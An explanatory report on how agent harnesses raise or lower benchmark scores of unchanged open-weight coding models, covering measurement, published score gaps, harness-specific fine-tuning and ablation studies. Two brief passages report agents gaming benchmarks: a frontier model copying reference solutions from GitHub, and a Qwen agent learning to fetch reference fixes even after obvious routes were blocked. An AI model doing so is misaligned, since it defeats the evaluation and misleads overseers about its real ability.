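# How much better agent harnesses raise the scores of unchanged open-weight models

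## What a harness does and how a gain is measured when the model stays fixed

An AI agent is a language model running inside a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, manages the text it receives and decides when a run ends. On its own, a model only turns text into text, so the harness opens files, runs tests and feeds the results back. A benchmark score therefore always measures the model and harness together. Developers update harnesses far more often than they retrain models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked five open-source coding harnesses and counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for each.

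The gap in speed matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. A company can restrict a closed model or take it offline if it turns out more capable than expected, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already copied. Those copies don't change unless someone trains them further, yet a better harness published a year later works for everyone who has one. Many harnesses are public too. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that users of OpenAI's coding harness Codex can point it at any model server that supports the right interface, and the newsletter writer rickhigh reports that SpaceXAI and DeepSeek have also released harnesses under open-source licences. A test on release day therefore measures an open model with the harnesses available then, and doesn't show how much later harnesses could raise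 the same model's scores.

### One bug fix, step by step

Given a bug report from an open-source Python project, the harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt holds general instructions, a list of tools with their parameters, a note on file permissions and network access, the working directory and the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command".

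Ben Sghaier and colleagues give an example from Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for its Qwen models. The model calls the shell to run pytest, a Python testing program. The harness executes the command and adds the output, which shows a failing test, to the conversation. It then queries the model again with the full conversation, which now contains the instructions, the bug report, the call and its output. The model then calls one tool to read the relevant source files and another to edit them, and the loop continues until the tests pass.

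The model retains nothing between these queries, so it works only from the text that the harness sends, which grows with every step. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text, counted in tokens (word fragments), that it can handle at one step. Harnesses deal with this limit by compaction, which shortens the history. Once the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation. If the list omits a detail, the model has to look it up again or work without it.

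The run ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, or when time runs out. Ben Sghaier and colleagues allowed 600 seconds per task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) allowed 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hit that limit in 78 runs, 65 of which still passed.

The benchmark grades only the result. An adapter, the code that connects the harness to the benchmark, extracts the agent's changes as a patch. In a careful set-up, the benchmark applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs tests that were hidden from the model. Some tests fail on the original code and pass only with a working fix, while others check that the fix broke nothing else. A task counts as resolved if all the tests pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

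### The parts that can change

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide a harness into six parts. A developer can rewrite any of them without touching a single weight:

- the observation interface, which determines how much of a file or a test log reaches the model, and in what form
- the context manager, which builds each prompt from the instructions and the history, and compacts the history when it gets long
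- the control loop, which reads the model's replies, retries after a malformed tool call and stops the run
- the action interface, meaning the tools themselves
- the store for files, notes and other state that has to survive from one step to the next
- the verification layer, which checks results, blocks forbidden actions and can send the model back to work when a check fails

Harnesses differ considerably on these points. The minimal harness mini-swe-agent gives the model one tool, a bash shell, and kills any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode, which Dan and colleagues also ran, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and set no time limit on commands. A test suite that takes 40 seconds finishes normally under Pi, but under mini-swe-agent the model has to run it in the background and wait. This difference is small, but it matters because an agent that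 never gets its test results has to guess whether its code works. Guo and colleagues credit an older harness, SWE-agent, with first showing that a redesigned interface can raise the score of a fixed model.

### Defining the gain

Write J(M,H) for the expected score of model M in harness H. If a benchmark has n tasks, and pᵢ(M,H) is the probability that the agent solves task i in a single attempt, then

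J(M,H) = [p₁(M,H) + p₂(M,H) + … + pₙ(M,H)] / n

Papers usually report an estimate of this under the name pass@1. (The related pass@k, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, rises with k even if the harness never changes.) The harness-only gain from replacing harness H1 with harness H2 is

J(M,H2) − J(M,H1)

expressed in percentage points, or just points. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, for instance, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. Going from Terminus 2 to Codex is then worth an estimated 5.2 points, provided the two runs differed in nothing else.

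Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use almost the same notation, B(M,H). They focus on comparing models, and want researchers either to use the same harness for every model or to test every combination of models and harnesses. Measuring a harness-only gain reverses the first design by testing one model with several harnesses.

The gain depends on the model, M in the formula. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harness that emphasises self-checking, which should help a model that is often wrongly confident more than it helps a cautious one. A harness that adds ten points to one model's score may therefore not add ten to another's.

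Open weights make the measurement more reliable. A company can update a hosted model without telling anyone, so a researcher who tests two harnesses a month apart may unknowingly test two different models. Ben Sghaier and colleagues avoided this by running an open-weight Qwen model on their own server, which guaranteed that every run used the same weights.

### What else has to stay fixed

Subtracting the scores isolates the harness's effect only if the tasks are the same, and they differ more often than one would expect. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Benchmarks also change over time. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show what kind of change was made. Version 4.0 follows 3.0 because the tasks and computing resources changed,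 so every agent has to be run again. A step from 4.0 to 4.1 means that only the grading changed, so stored results only need to be regraded.

Grading alone can change a score. The original grader of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro could not apply its hidden tests when an agent had edited certain files that the tests also changed. Dan and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs between them this way, and none with a repaired grader. Internet access can also inflate scores. During the same overhaul, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that were marked as solved, and only 237 of those still passed once the engineers blocked the site. A new harness with a good web-search tool would have seemed much better on that benchmark because it helped the model find the solutions.

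Scores also depend on reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much text a model generates for itself before it acts. On the in-house benchmark of Cursor, which makes a code editor, Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 64.2% at low effort and 72.9% at the maximum. That 8.7-point difference is larger than the gain from many new harnesses. A fair comparison uses the same effort on both sides, but Epoch AI warns that some harnesses on Terminal-Bench set or adjust the effort themselves, in ways that an outside evaluator can't see or correct. A fully clean comparison may be impossible for those harnesses.

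The number of attempts also has to match, and so should the time and token budgets, though budgets are a borderline case because stopping rules are part of the harness. If H2 raises the score by keeping the model working where H1 stopped too early, that counts as a harness improvement. An evaluator can also raise the score by extending the time limit from ten minutes to an hour without changing the code, but that gain comes from more computing power.

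Giving an agent more resources can raise its score both by preventing spurious failures and by letting it solve more tasks. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings and found a 6-point difference between the tightest and the most generous. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. Preventing spurious failures only corrects the measurement, which is why Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, a limit that frontier models rarely reach.

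It is sensible to give both harnesses the same token cap, let each use the tokens in its own way, and report the number used next to the score. People running an open model can also buy more computing time, so gains from a higher cap matter in practice, but they should be reported separately.

### Three benchmarks

Most of the measurements use one of three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, filtered by software engineers to remove unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Frontier systems have since saturated it. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It then announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The issues may also be in the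 models' training data. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could, for some tasks, reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, many of which need changes across several files. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that frontier pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the company's recommendation to use the benchmark. Dan and colleagues then repaired some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642. The best system resolves 99.4% of the tasks in this second version.

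Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, from debugging to system administration and scientific computing, and each task comes with its own software environment and tests. Newer versions are much harder. Fable 5 in Anthropic's harness Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, so comparing scores from different versions can't show a harness's effect. On the 66 tasks of version 4.0, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, first with 67.2%.

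Memorised fixes raise both J(M,H1) and J(M,H2), so contamination probably distorts the difference less than it distorts either score. The distortion doesn't cancel completely, because a better harness can add little on a task that the model can answer from memory. Saturation is a worse problem. The open-weight Kimi K3 resolves 97.5% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro in mini-swe-agent, so a better harness could add at most 2.5 points. A small gain there is therefore weak evidence that harnesses no longer matter.

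### Sampling error

A study estimates J by running the agent on a limited number of tasks and counting the successes, so the estimate depends partly on luck. If the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool and the agent attempts each once, the standard error of a resolve rate p on n tasks is √(p(1−p)/n). Ben Sghaier and colleagues used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At a resolve rate of 30%, the standard error on 50 tasks is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or about 6.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 43%. With 642 tasks, the standard error at the same rate is 1.8 points.

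A gain is the difference between two such scores, so it includes the error of both. For two separate samples of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points. Running both harnesses on the same tasks reduces this error, because a task that is hard in one harness tends to be hard in the other, and the luck of which tasks were drawn partly cancels. If H2 solves five tasks that H1 missed and fails two that H1 solved, the gain is three tasks out of 50, or 6 points. The standard error is about 5 points, so the true gain could easily be zero.

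Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran every task twice, which averages out some of the chance within a task. This helps because single-run scores can vary a lot. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. But repetition adds no new tasks. The error margins of about 3 points on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reflect only variation between runs. An estimate of how an agent would do on terminal work in general also has to allow for the small number of tasks, which can add up to 6 points of standard error with 66 tasks and a score near 60%.

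## Published scores: one open model, several reported results

Developers usually announce an open-weight model with a SWE-bench Verified score from their own harness. Other people then test the same weights in a different harness, and the two scores sometimes differ by 10 points or more, compared with a sampling error of about 2 points on 500 tasks. Such pairs of scores are easy to find, but the second tester usually changes other things besides the harness, which makes the difference hard to interpret.

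Many of the outside tests use mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a bash shell. The SWE-bench team runs it in the same configuration for every model on its "bash-only" leaderboard, without tuning it for higher scores. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed that month's full run because its results were not self-reported by the labs. Vals AI, a testing company, also used mini-swe-agent for nearly every model in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Even when every model gets the same harness, it can suit some models much better than others.

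The widest gap is for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 62.4%, while the bash-only leaderboard lists 26%. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) points out this gap and a smaller one for Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Devstral Small 2 scores 68.0% in Mistral's harness and 56.4% on the leaderboard. Alibaba reports 69.6% for its Qwen3-Coder-480B, and *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's leaderboard score as 55.4%.

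A third set of scores comes from *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026). The team built a harness at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and ran each model five times on the full benchmark.

| Model | Developer's score | Bash-only leaderboard | Vals AI, mini-swe-agent | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | 26.0% | 33.6% | above 62.4% |
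| Devstral Small 2 | 68.0% | 56.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6% | 55.4% | – | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.2% | – | 70.0% | 76.2% |

An outside team therefore beat OpenAI's figure for gpt-oss-120b and came within about 2 points of Alibaba's for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Across four benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues matched or exceeded the published score in 61 of 66 cases, counting a published score as matched if it fell inside their 95% interval. This makes it unlikely that the high scores depended on something only the developers had. But Gupta and colleagues' harness is less uniform than mini-swe-agent, since it adapts some prompts and tools to each model family. For example, it gives GPT models an editing tool that accepts patches in the format those models tend to use.

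### What differed besides the harness

Reasoning effort could account for much of the gpt-oss-120b gap. OpenAI obtained 62.4% at high effort, 52.6% at medium and 47.9% at low. If the leaderboard's 26% came from a low-effort run, the like-for-like gap would be 21.9 points instead of 36.4. It might be even smaller, because effort can matter more outside OpenAI's harness. On the separate SWE-rebench leaderboard, high effort nearly doubled the model's resolve rate. A similar increase would raise 26% to about 50%, leaving about 12 points to be explained by other differences between the runs.

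The choice of tasks affects the score much less. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the same 477-task subset it used for o3 and o4-mini. Even if the model had failed all 23 excluded tasks, its score on the full set would be 59.5%. Epoch AI also excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its infrastructure, and on its *SWE-bench Verified* page it calls the effect on scores negligible.

The number of attempts probably doesn't explain the gap either, since both scores are pass@1. The turn limit might, but Mavrin points out that OpenAI disclosed neither its harness nor its tools, so outsiders can't compare the limits. A limit can matter a lot for models that work in many small steps. Alibaba's Qwen Team reports in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) that the average run grew from 50 turns to 130 as it trained this later, smaller model. A cap of 100 turns, which several studies use, would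 cut many such runs short.

Scores may also differ because test setups allow different network access. The Qwen Team found that its agent learned during training to fetch reference fixes from GitHub, even after the obvious routes had been removed. The team added a filter to block this. If only the neutral tester blocks such copying, the resulting gap in scores does not reflect harness quality.

The name of a harness doesn't fully specify it. The bash-only leaderboard and Vals AI both ran gpt-oss-120b in mini-swe-agent, but their scores differ by 7.6 points. Versions 1.x of mini-swe-agent read the model's commands from its ordinary text, while versions 2.x use structured tool calls, and the SWE-bench team warns that results from the two are not necessarily comparable. The team also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to 0 for 1.x runs where the model allowed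 it. OpenAI recommends 1 for gpt-oss.

### The missing tool

Mavrin found more direct evidence of a harness problem in the leaderboard's logs, where gpt-oss-120b called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although mini-swe-agent has no such tool. apply_patch is a tool in OpenAI's Codex, and the model had apparently learned to edit files with it. Each call failed, so the model had to find another way to make the edit.

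To find out which other tools the smaller gpt-oss-20b calls by default, Mavrin ran it without any tool definitions and recorded its calls. It called apply_patch, a shell, and tools for listing directories, searching and opening files. When prompted to describe its tools, it also listed more than 170, but it rarely called most of them, so Mavrin treated those as made up.

The message format was a second problem. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a format called harmony, which puts the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer into separate channels. OpenAI says using the format correctly is critical to the models' best performance. Most software for running open models converts harmony into a more common format and back, which can distort the text. Mavrin wrote a harness that keeps harmony throughout and offers the tools the model was trained to use. With this harness, gpt-oss-20b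 scored 60.4% at high effort, compared with a published 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with 53.2%.

The match at medium effort is more convincing than the one at high effort, because in the high-effort runs Mavrin restarted tasks that had overflowed the context window until the model gave a final answer, which amounts to extra attempts. The experiment covers only the 20b model, and because Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, it doesn't separate their effects. Mavrin infers that the same mismatch explains the whole 36-point gap for the 120b model, which goes too far while the effort setting behind the 26% is uncertain. Still, the high score that Gupta and colleagues obtained for the 120b model supports the general idea. Claude Code, a full-featured harness built for another company's models, helped much less, with gpt-oss-120b scoring 37.6% on Red Hat's *Coding Agent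 Leaderboard v0.1.3*.

No comparable investigation exists for Devstral Small 2 or Qwen3-Coder-480B. Their gaps of 11.6 and 14.2 points may have similar causes, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. The low figure for Qwen3-Coder-480B, at least, is not due to chance. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark paper about users who edit code while an agent is working, reports that the model averaged 57.2% over three runs of an ordinary SWE-bench Verified test.

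### Newer open models

The gaps look smaller for open models from 2026, though fewer complete comparisons exist. Qwen3.6-27B scores 7.2 points lower in Vals AI's mini-swe-agent run than Alibaba reported, but recovers most of the difference in the AWS harness. Zhang and colleagues cite third-party monitoring that found a spread of up to 15 points between harnesses for Kimi K2 Thinking, a slightly earlier model.

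A 7-point gap is barely large enough to matter, because independent testers' scores for the same model also differ by several points. Kimi K2.6 scores 76.2% at Vals AI and 70.3% in *SWE-Touch*, and GLM 5.1 scores 76.4% and 72.7%. MiniMax M2.7 scores lower at Vals AI (73.8%) than in *SWE-Touch* (76.5%). Scores agree more closely when both testers use mini-swe-agent. The bash-only leaderboard and Vals AI differ by 0.8 points on Kimi K2.5, 1.4 on GLM-5 and 2.4 on DeepSeek V3.2.

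SWE-bench Verified is too saturated to measure how much a better harness helps the latest models. With mini-swe-agent, GLM 5.3 already resolves 95.4% of the tasks and Kimi K3 resolves 93.4%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases.

Scores on harder tasks still seem to depend somewhat on the harness. The Qwen Team ran DeepSeek V3.2 in both SWE-agent and the minimal mini-swe-agent, with the same limit of 300 turns. With mini-swe-agent, the model scored 3.0 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 13.6 points lower on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, where it fell from 46.0% to 32.4%.

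### Equal scores on SWE-EVO

Qwen3-Coder-480B's 14-point gap on SWE-bench Verified disappears in a study that controlled more of the conditions. Le and colleagues built SWE-EVO from the release histories of seven Python projects. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent must turn one version of a project into the next, given the release notes and any linked discussions. The reference solutions change 21 files on average. The researchers tested models in OpenHands and SWE-agent, allowed about 100 steps in each, set reasoning models to medium effort and blocked internet access.

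Qwen3-Coder-480B resolved 7 of 48 tasks (14.58%) in each harness. With so few tasks, a 95% interval around that score runs from about 7% to 27%, so the model's true scores in the two harnesses could differ by several points. The result suggests that the model performs about equally well in either, but both are full-featured harnesses with dedicated file-editing tools, so it doesn't rule out a much lower score in a bash-only harness.

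For seven of the other nine open models, scores in the two harnesses also differed by about 6 points (three tasks) or less. The exceptions were GLM-4.7, which resolved 4.17% of tasks in OpenHands and 39.58% in SWE-agent, and GLM-5, which resolved 8.33% and 37.50%. Nearly all their patches applied cleanly in both harnesses, so malformed patches don't explain the difference. Le and colleagues take the difference as a sign that these models are sensitive to the harness.

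There are reasons to be cautious about the GLM results, however. They contradict the paper's own claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best model, at 25%. And when the Qwen Team ran GLM-4.7 in SWE-agent and OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, the scores were only 3.6 points apart. A harness may have a larger effect on long tasks, but a fault in one set of runs is at least as plausible an explanation.

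### Training on one harness's output

Training can make a model depend on a particular harness. To teach a model agentic coding, developers often run a stronger "teacher" model on many tasks in one harness, log every step and keep the runs that pass the tests. They then fine-tune the new model on these runs, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to produce what the teacher produced at each step. The new model learns good debugging strategy along with the names of that harness's tools, the order of their arguments and the exact punctuation of a call.

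Most of this data in the open-source world comes from a single harness, OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, examined the consequences by testing four fine-tuned models and the two models from which their developers had started. They used four harnesses, with a limit of 100 turns. The scores on SWE-bench Verified were as follows, with the starting models marked "base":

| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
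|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

The Nebius model, fine-tuned on OpenHands runs, scores 29.3 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. Five of the six OpenHands figures come from the models' developers, so the gap could be partly due to other differences in set-up. But the Nebius model also scores 25.6 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in Claude Code, and Thangarajah and colleagues ran both tests.

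SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser can't read, so most runs contained no usable action. SERA-32B and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code because their context windows conflicted with a hard-coded limit there, which the researchers had to work around to get a score. An evaluator who doesn't read the logs could easily mistake such failures for a lack of ability.

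Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because the base models vary less. The base models do vary less in points, with spans of 21.0 and 13.6 compared with 27.8 to 44.2 for the fine-tuned models. But a model that starts at 29% can lose fewer points than one that starts at 50%. In mini-swe-agent, base Qwen3-32B keeps only 28% of its OpenHands score, a smaller share than any of the three models fine-tuned from it. SWE-Lego, which was fine-tuned only on OpenHands runs, even loses fewer points than its base model, 15.0 against 21.0. Fine-tuning on one harness evidently increases dependence on it in some cases, but a minimal harness is also harder for a weak model to use.

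A second experiment in the same paper gives cleaner evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs from Claude Code. The model's score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, but by only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. Much of what the model learned therefore helped mainly in the harness that produced its training data.

They attribute the dependence to planning, such as how a harness divides up the work and when it moves from exploring to editing. This may be part of the explanation, but asking the Nebius model to write a plan first restored only 2.2 of the 13.9 points it had lost in OpenCode.

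The Qwen Team also found that training on one harness's runs transfers poorly to others. Skills learned in SWE-agent carried over to OpenHands moderately well, but not the reverse. To address this, the team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on runs from six harnesses and on many tool-call formats. Adding formats raised the score even when the amount of data stayed the same. The finished model scores 70.6% in SWE-agent, 71.1% in mini-swe-agent and 71.3% in OpenHands. But Nex-N1, which also learned from several formats, still drops to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent, so varied training doesn't guarantee a fix.

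### A gain or a loss

The 36-point gap between gpt-oss-120b's scores could be described as the gain from a good harness or the loss from an unfamiliar one, and the two descriptions lead to different forecasts. If the low score reflects a mismatch between the model and the harness, a later harness that raises the score from 26% to 60% only restores what OpenAI demonstrated on release day. A score would have to exceed 62.4% to show that the weights can do more than that. Adding the 36 points to OpenAI's 62.4% to predict what future harnesses might achieve would count the same ability twice.

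The restored points are still a real improvement for people who download the model. As of March 2026, seven months after the release, Mavrin knew of no independent reproduction of the published gpt-oss-20b scores with tools. During that time, most users probably had a much weaker agent than the model card described, and a better harness could then make up the difference without any training. An evaluator who tested the model only in a generic harness would have underestimated what those users would soon be able to do.

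The figures from Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that both descriptions are partly true. Switching from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent lowers the Nebius model's score by 29.3 points and its base model's by 11.2. The 11.2 points show roughly how much more OpenHands helps a model with no special training in it, and the other 18.1 show roughly how much the Nebius model loses because mini-swe-agent is unfamiliar. The Nebius model still beats its base model in all four harnesses, so the training also taught it skills that don't depend on OpenHands.

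Published scores can't supply this kind of breakdown. They show that the same open model can score 10 to 36 points apart when different groups test it, but the widest gaps attract the most attention, and developers have an incentive to report the setup in which their model does best. Only a controlled comparison can attribute a gap to the harness.

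## Experiments that change one part of the harness

The cleanest way to measure how much a harness alone raises scores is to switch a few features of one harness on or off. The model, adapter and grading stay the same, so any difference in score comes from those features or from chance. Two studies from 2026 did this with open-weight models. In both, managing the conversation history raised scores a lot with a small context window, but the gain mostly disappeared with a large one.

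### Shortening old tool results

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of a harness called Yuj. In the control, Yuj sends the model the whole conversation at every step. The run stops when the conversation no longer fits the context window, even if the patch is unfinished.

In the treatment configuration, Yuj still keeps the whole conversation in memory but builds a shorter version of it for each query. It includes tool results in full until the prompt reaches about half the context window. Then it shortens all but the four newest, keeping the beginning and end of each and marking the gap. The permitted length of a shortened result halves each time the number of newer results doubles. The task description and the model's own replies stay unchanged. Because the rule is mechanical, it needs no extra call to the model.

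In the treatment, Yuj also looks for signs of stalled work, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit. When it finds one, it sends the model a message telling it to try something else. A few safeguards deal with predictable command problems, for example by putting test commands into the expected form.

In one run on a bug in the web framework Django, the model repeated a call from seven turns earlier and had not yet edited any source code. The detector fired on turn 32, and Yuj prompted the model to change its approach. By turn 60 the prompt was so long that Yuj began shortening it, cutting one early tool result from 26,684 characters to 512.

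Lewis ran Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compressed to four bits per weight, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt had 480 seconds. The numbers of tasks solved were as follows:

| Context window | Control | Treatment | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | +17.2 (10.7 to 23.7) |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | +6.5 (0.6 to 13.0) |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) |

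With the smallest window, the mean fail-to-pass fraction also rose from 28% to 49%. This fraction is the share of initially failing tests that a patch makes pass, averaged over tasks, so partial fixes raise it too.

The treatment seems to restore ability that the model loses with a small window. In the control configuration, the model solves 59 fewer tasks when the window shrinks from 262,144 to 20,480 tokens. The treatment recovers 29 of those 59, or about half. The share is only approximate because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times. When the window is large, the treatment doesn't help the model solve more of these tasks.

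Much of the loss occurs because an agent has to read code before it can change any, and in a small context window the reading alone can end the run. Lewis estimated how much reading a task could require before half the runs stopped without making any edits. This limit was 0.71 times the window size in the control configuration and about 1.8 times with the treatment.

The pattern was similar on 316 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that Lewis chose because they require a lot of reading. Complete solutions rose from 31 to 72 with a 49,152-token window, but went from 101 to 99 with the widest one. FeatureBench, where agents add features to existing software, was a partial exception. Its mean fail-to-pass fraction rose from 10.5% to 19.6% in a tight window and from 23.9% to 30.7% in the wide one. The second result is weak evidence that the gain persists when there is enough room, because the agent completed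 only 5 of the 183 tasks in either wide-window configuration and the comparison paired an early version of the treatment with a later, corrected control.

Lewis then applied the same settings to three more open-weight models at 20,480 tokens, without retuning them:

| Model | Tasks solved, control | Tasks solved, treatment | Mean fail-to-pass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral | 22 | 53 | 17% → 37% |
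| Qwen3.8-27B | 32 | 54 | 20% → 35% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 16 | 25 | 12% → 18% |

The increase in solved tasks for NVIDIA's Nemotron model could be due to chance (p = 0.064), but the other two increases are too large to be due to chance. A simple rule developed on one model therefore carried over to models from two other companies, unlike much of what models learn from training on a single harness.

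The extra solutions still count as a harness-only gain, but users have to pay for more computing. In the tight-window Verified comparison, the treatment runs took about twice as many turns as the control runs and processed 80.7 million prompt tokens instead of 37.8 million, mainly because they continued where the control runs had stopped. They used about 28% more prompt tokens per solved task.

Lewis tested the parts of the treatment only together. Shortening seems to have produced most of the effect on Verified, since according to the logs it operated in 140 of the 169 tight-window runs, while the detector triggered a response in only 31. On SWE-Bench Pro, the detector triggered responses in about half the runs, so it may have contributed more there.

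The gain would probably be smaller for someone switching from an established harness, because Yuj's control configuration has no compaction, whereas Codex, for example, compacts the history by default. Lewis also chose the settings during earlier development that included runs from the same benchmark families, so they could fit these tasks unusually well. Each configuration ran only once per task, but luck can't plausibly explain the main result, in which the agent solved 34 tasks only with the treatment and 5 only without it.

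### Context management, planning and tools

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, separately tested the parts that Lewis had bundled and added two more, planning and the choice of tools. They built their own harness and ran four open-weight models on their own servers: NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B. Every model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a limit of 300 steps.

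The table shows how many points each part added on SWE-bench Verified. The planning and tool comparisons used a 128,000-token window with context management switched on.

| Model | Context management, 32,000 tokens | Context management, 128,000 tokens | Planning | Dedicated tools instead of bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +11.8 | +0.4 | +11.6 | +15.0 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | +30.8 | +3.8 | −2.6 | +1.6 |
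| Nemotron-3 550B | +49.2 | +6.0 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | +51.2 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +23.2 |

The context management in the table works in two stages. When the history passes 60% of the usable window, the harness replaces bulky old tool outputs with short stubs. If the history still exceeds 85%, a separate call to the same model summarises the oldest part. This prevented all overflows, which otherwise occurred in 78.7% of SWE-bench runs with a 32,000-token window and 8.7% with a 128,000-token window.

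In the small window, the better models gained most from context management. All four models scored between 6% and 13% without it, because most runs ended before the model could finish. Adding it raised Mistral-Medium to 63.8% but Nemotron-3 30B to only 21.2%. At 128,000 tokens, only Nemotron-3 550B's gain of 6.0 points was statistically significant.

Using some form of context management mattered much more than using a sophisticated one. Fan and colleagues also tried stubs alone, summaries alone, and stubs with a tool for retrieving the deleted text. At 128,000 tokens, the four policies scored within 2.4 points of one another for every model. The models rarely used the retrieval tool, and it did not raise scores on average. The two-stage policy was the cheapest. A harness that already compacts its history would therefore gain little accuracy from a better method, at least on tasks of this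 length.

Planning had a large effect on only one model. With planning on, the harness prompts the model for a plan before it acts, adds the current plan to every later prompt and gives the model a tool for updating it. Without planning, Nemotron-3 30B often stopped almost immediately. Its median run lasted 5 turns instead of 40, and 68.6% of its runs ended without an edit, compared with 27.8% with planning. The two strongest models kept working without a plan, and their score changes were small enough to be due to chance. Planning cut their costs on SWE-bench by about 30%, mostly because they used fewer turns to recheck finished edits.

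The results for tools are less consistent. The full set has a bash shell and separate tools for reading, editing and searching files. When Nemotron-3 30B had only bash, it kept calling tools that weren't available, much as gpt-oss-120b did with apply_patch. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call. But Nemotron-3 550B did better with only bash, at about half the cost on SWE-bench, because it could combine several operations in one command.

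Mistral-Medium had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with the full set of tools, but it lost 23.2 points with bash alone, and almost a third of its bash-only runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, it solved six more tasks with bash alone than with all the tools, though a difference that small could be chance. The kind of work and a model's familiarity with particular tools seem to matter as much as its general ability. The dedicated tools also included automatic error checks on edited Python files, so some of their benefit may come from those checks.

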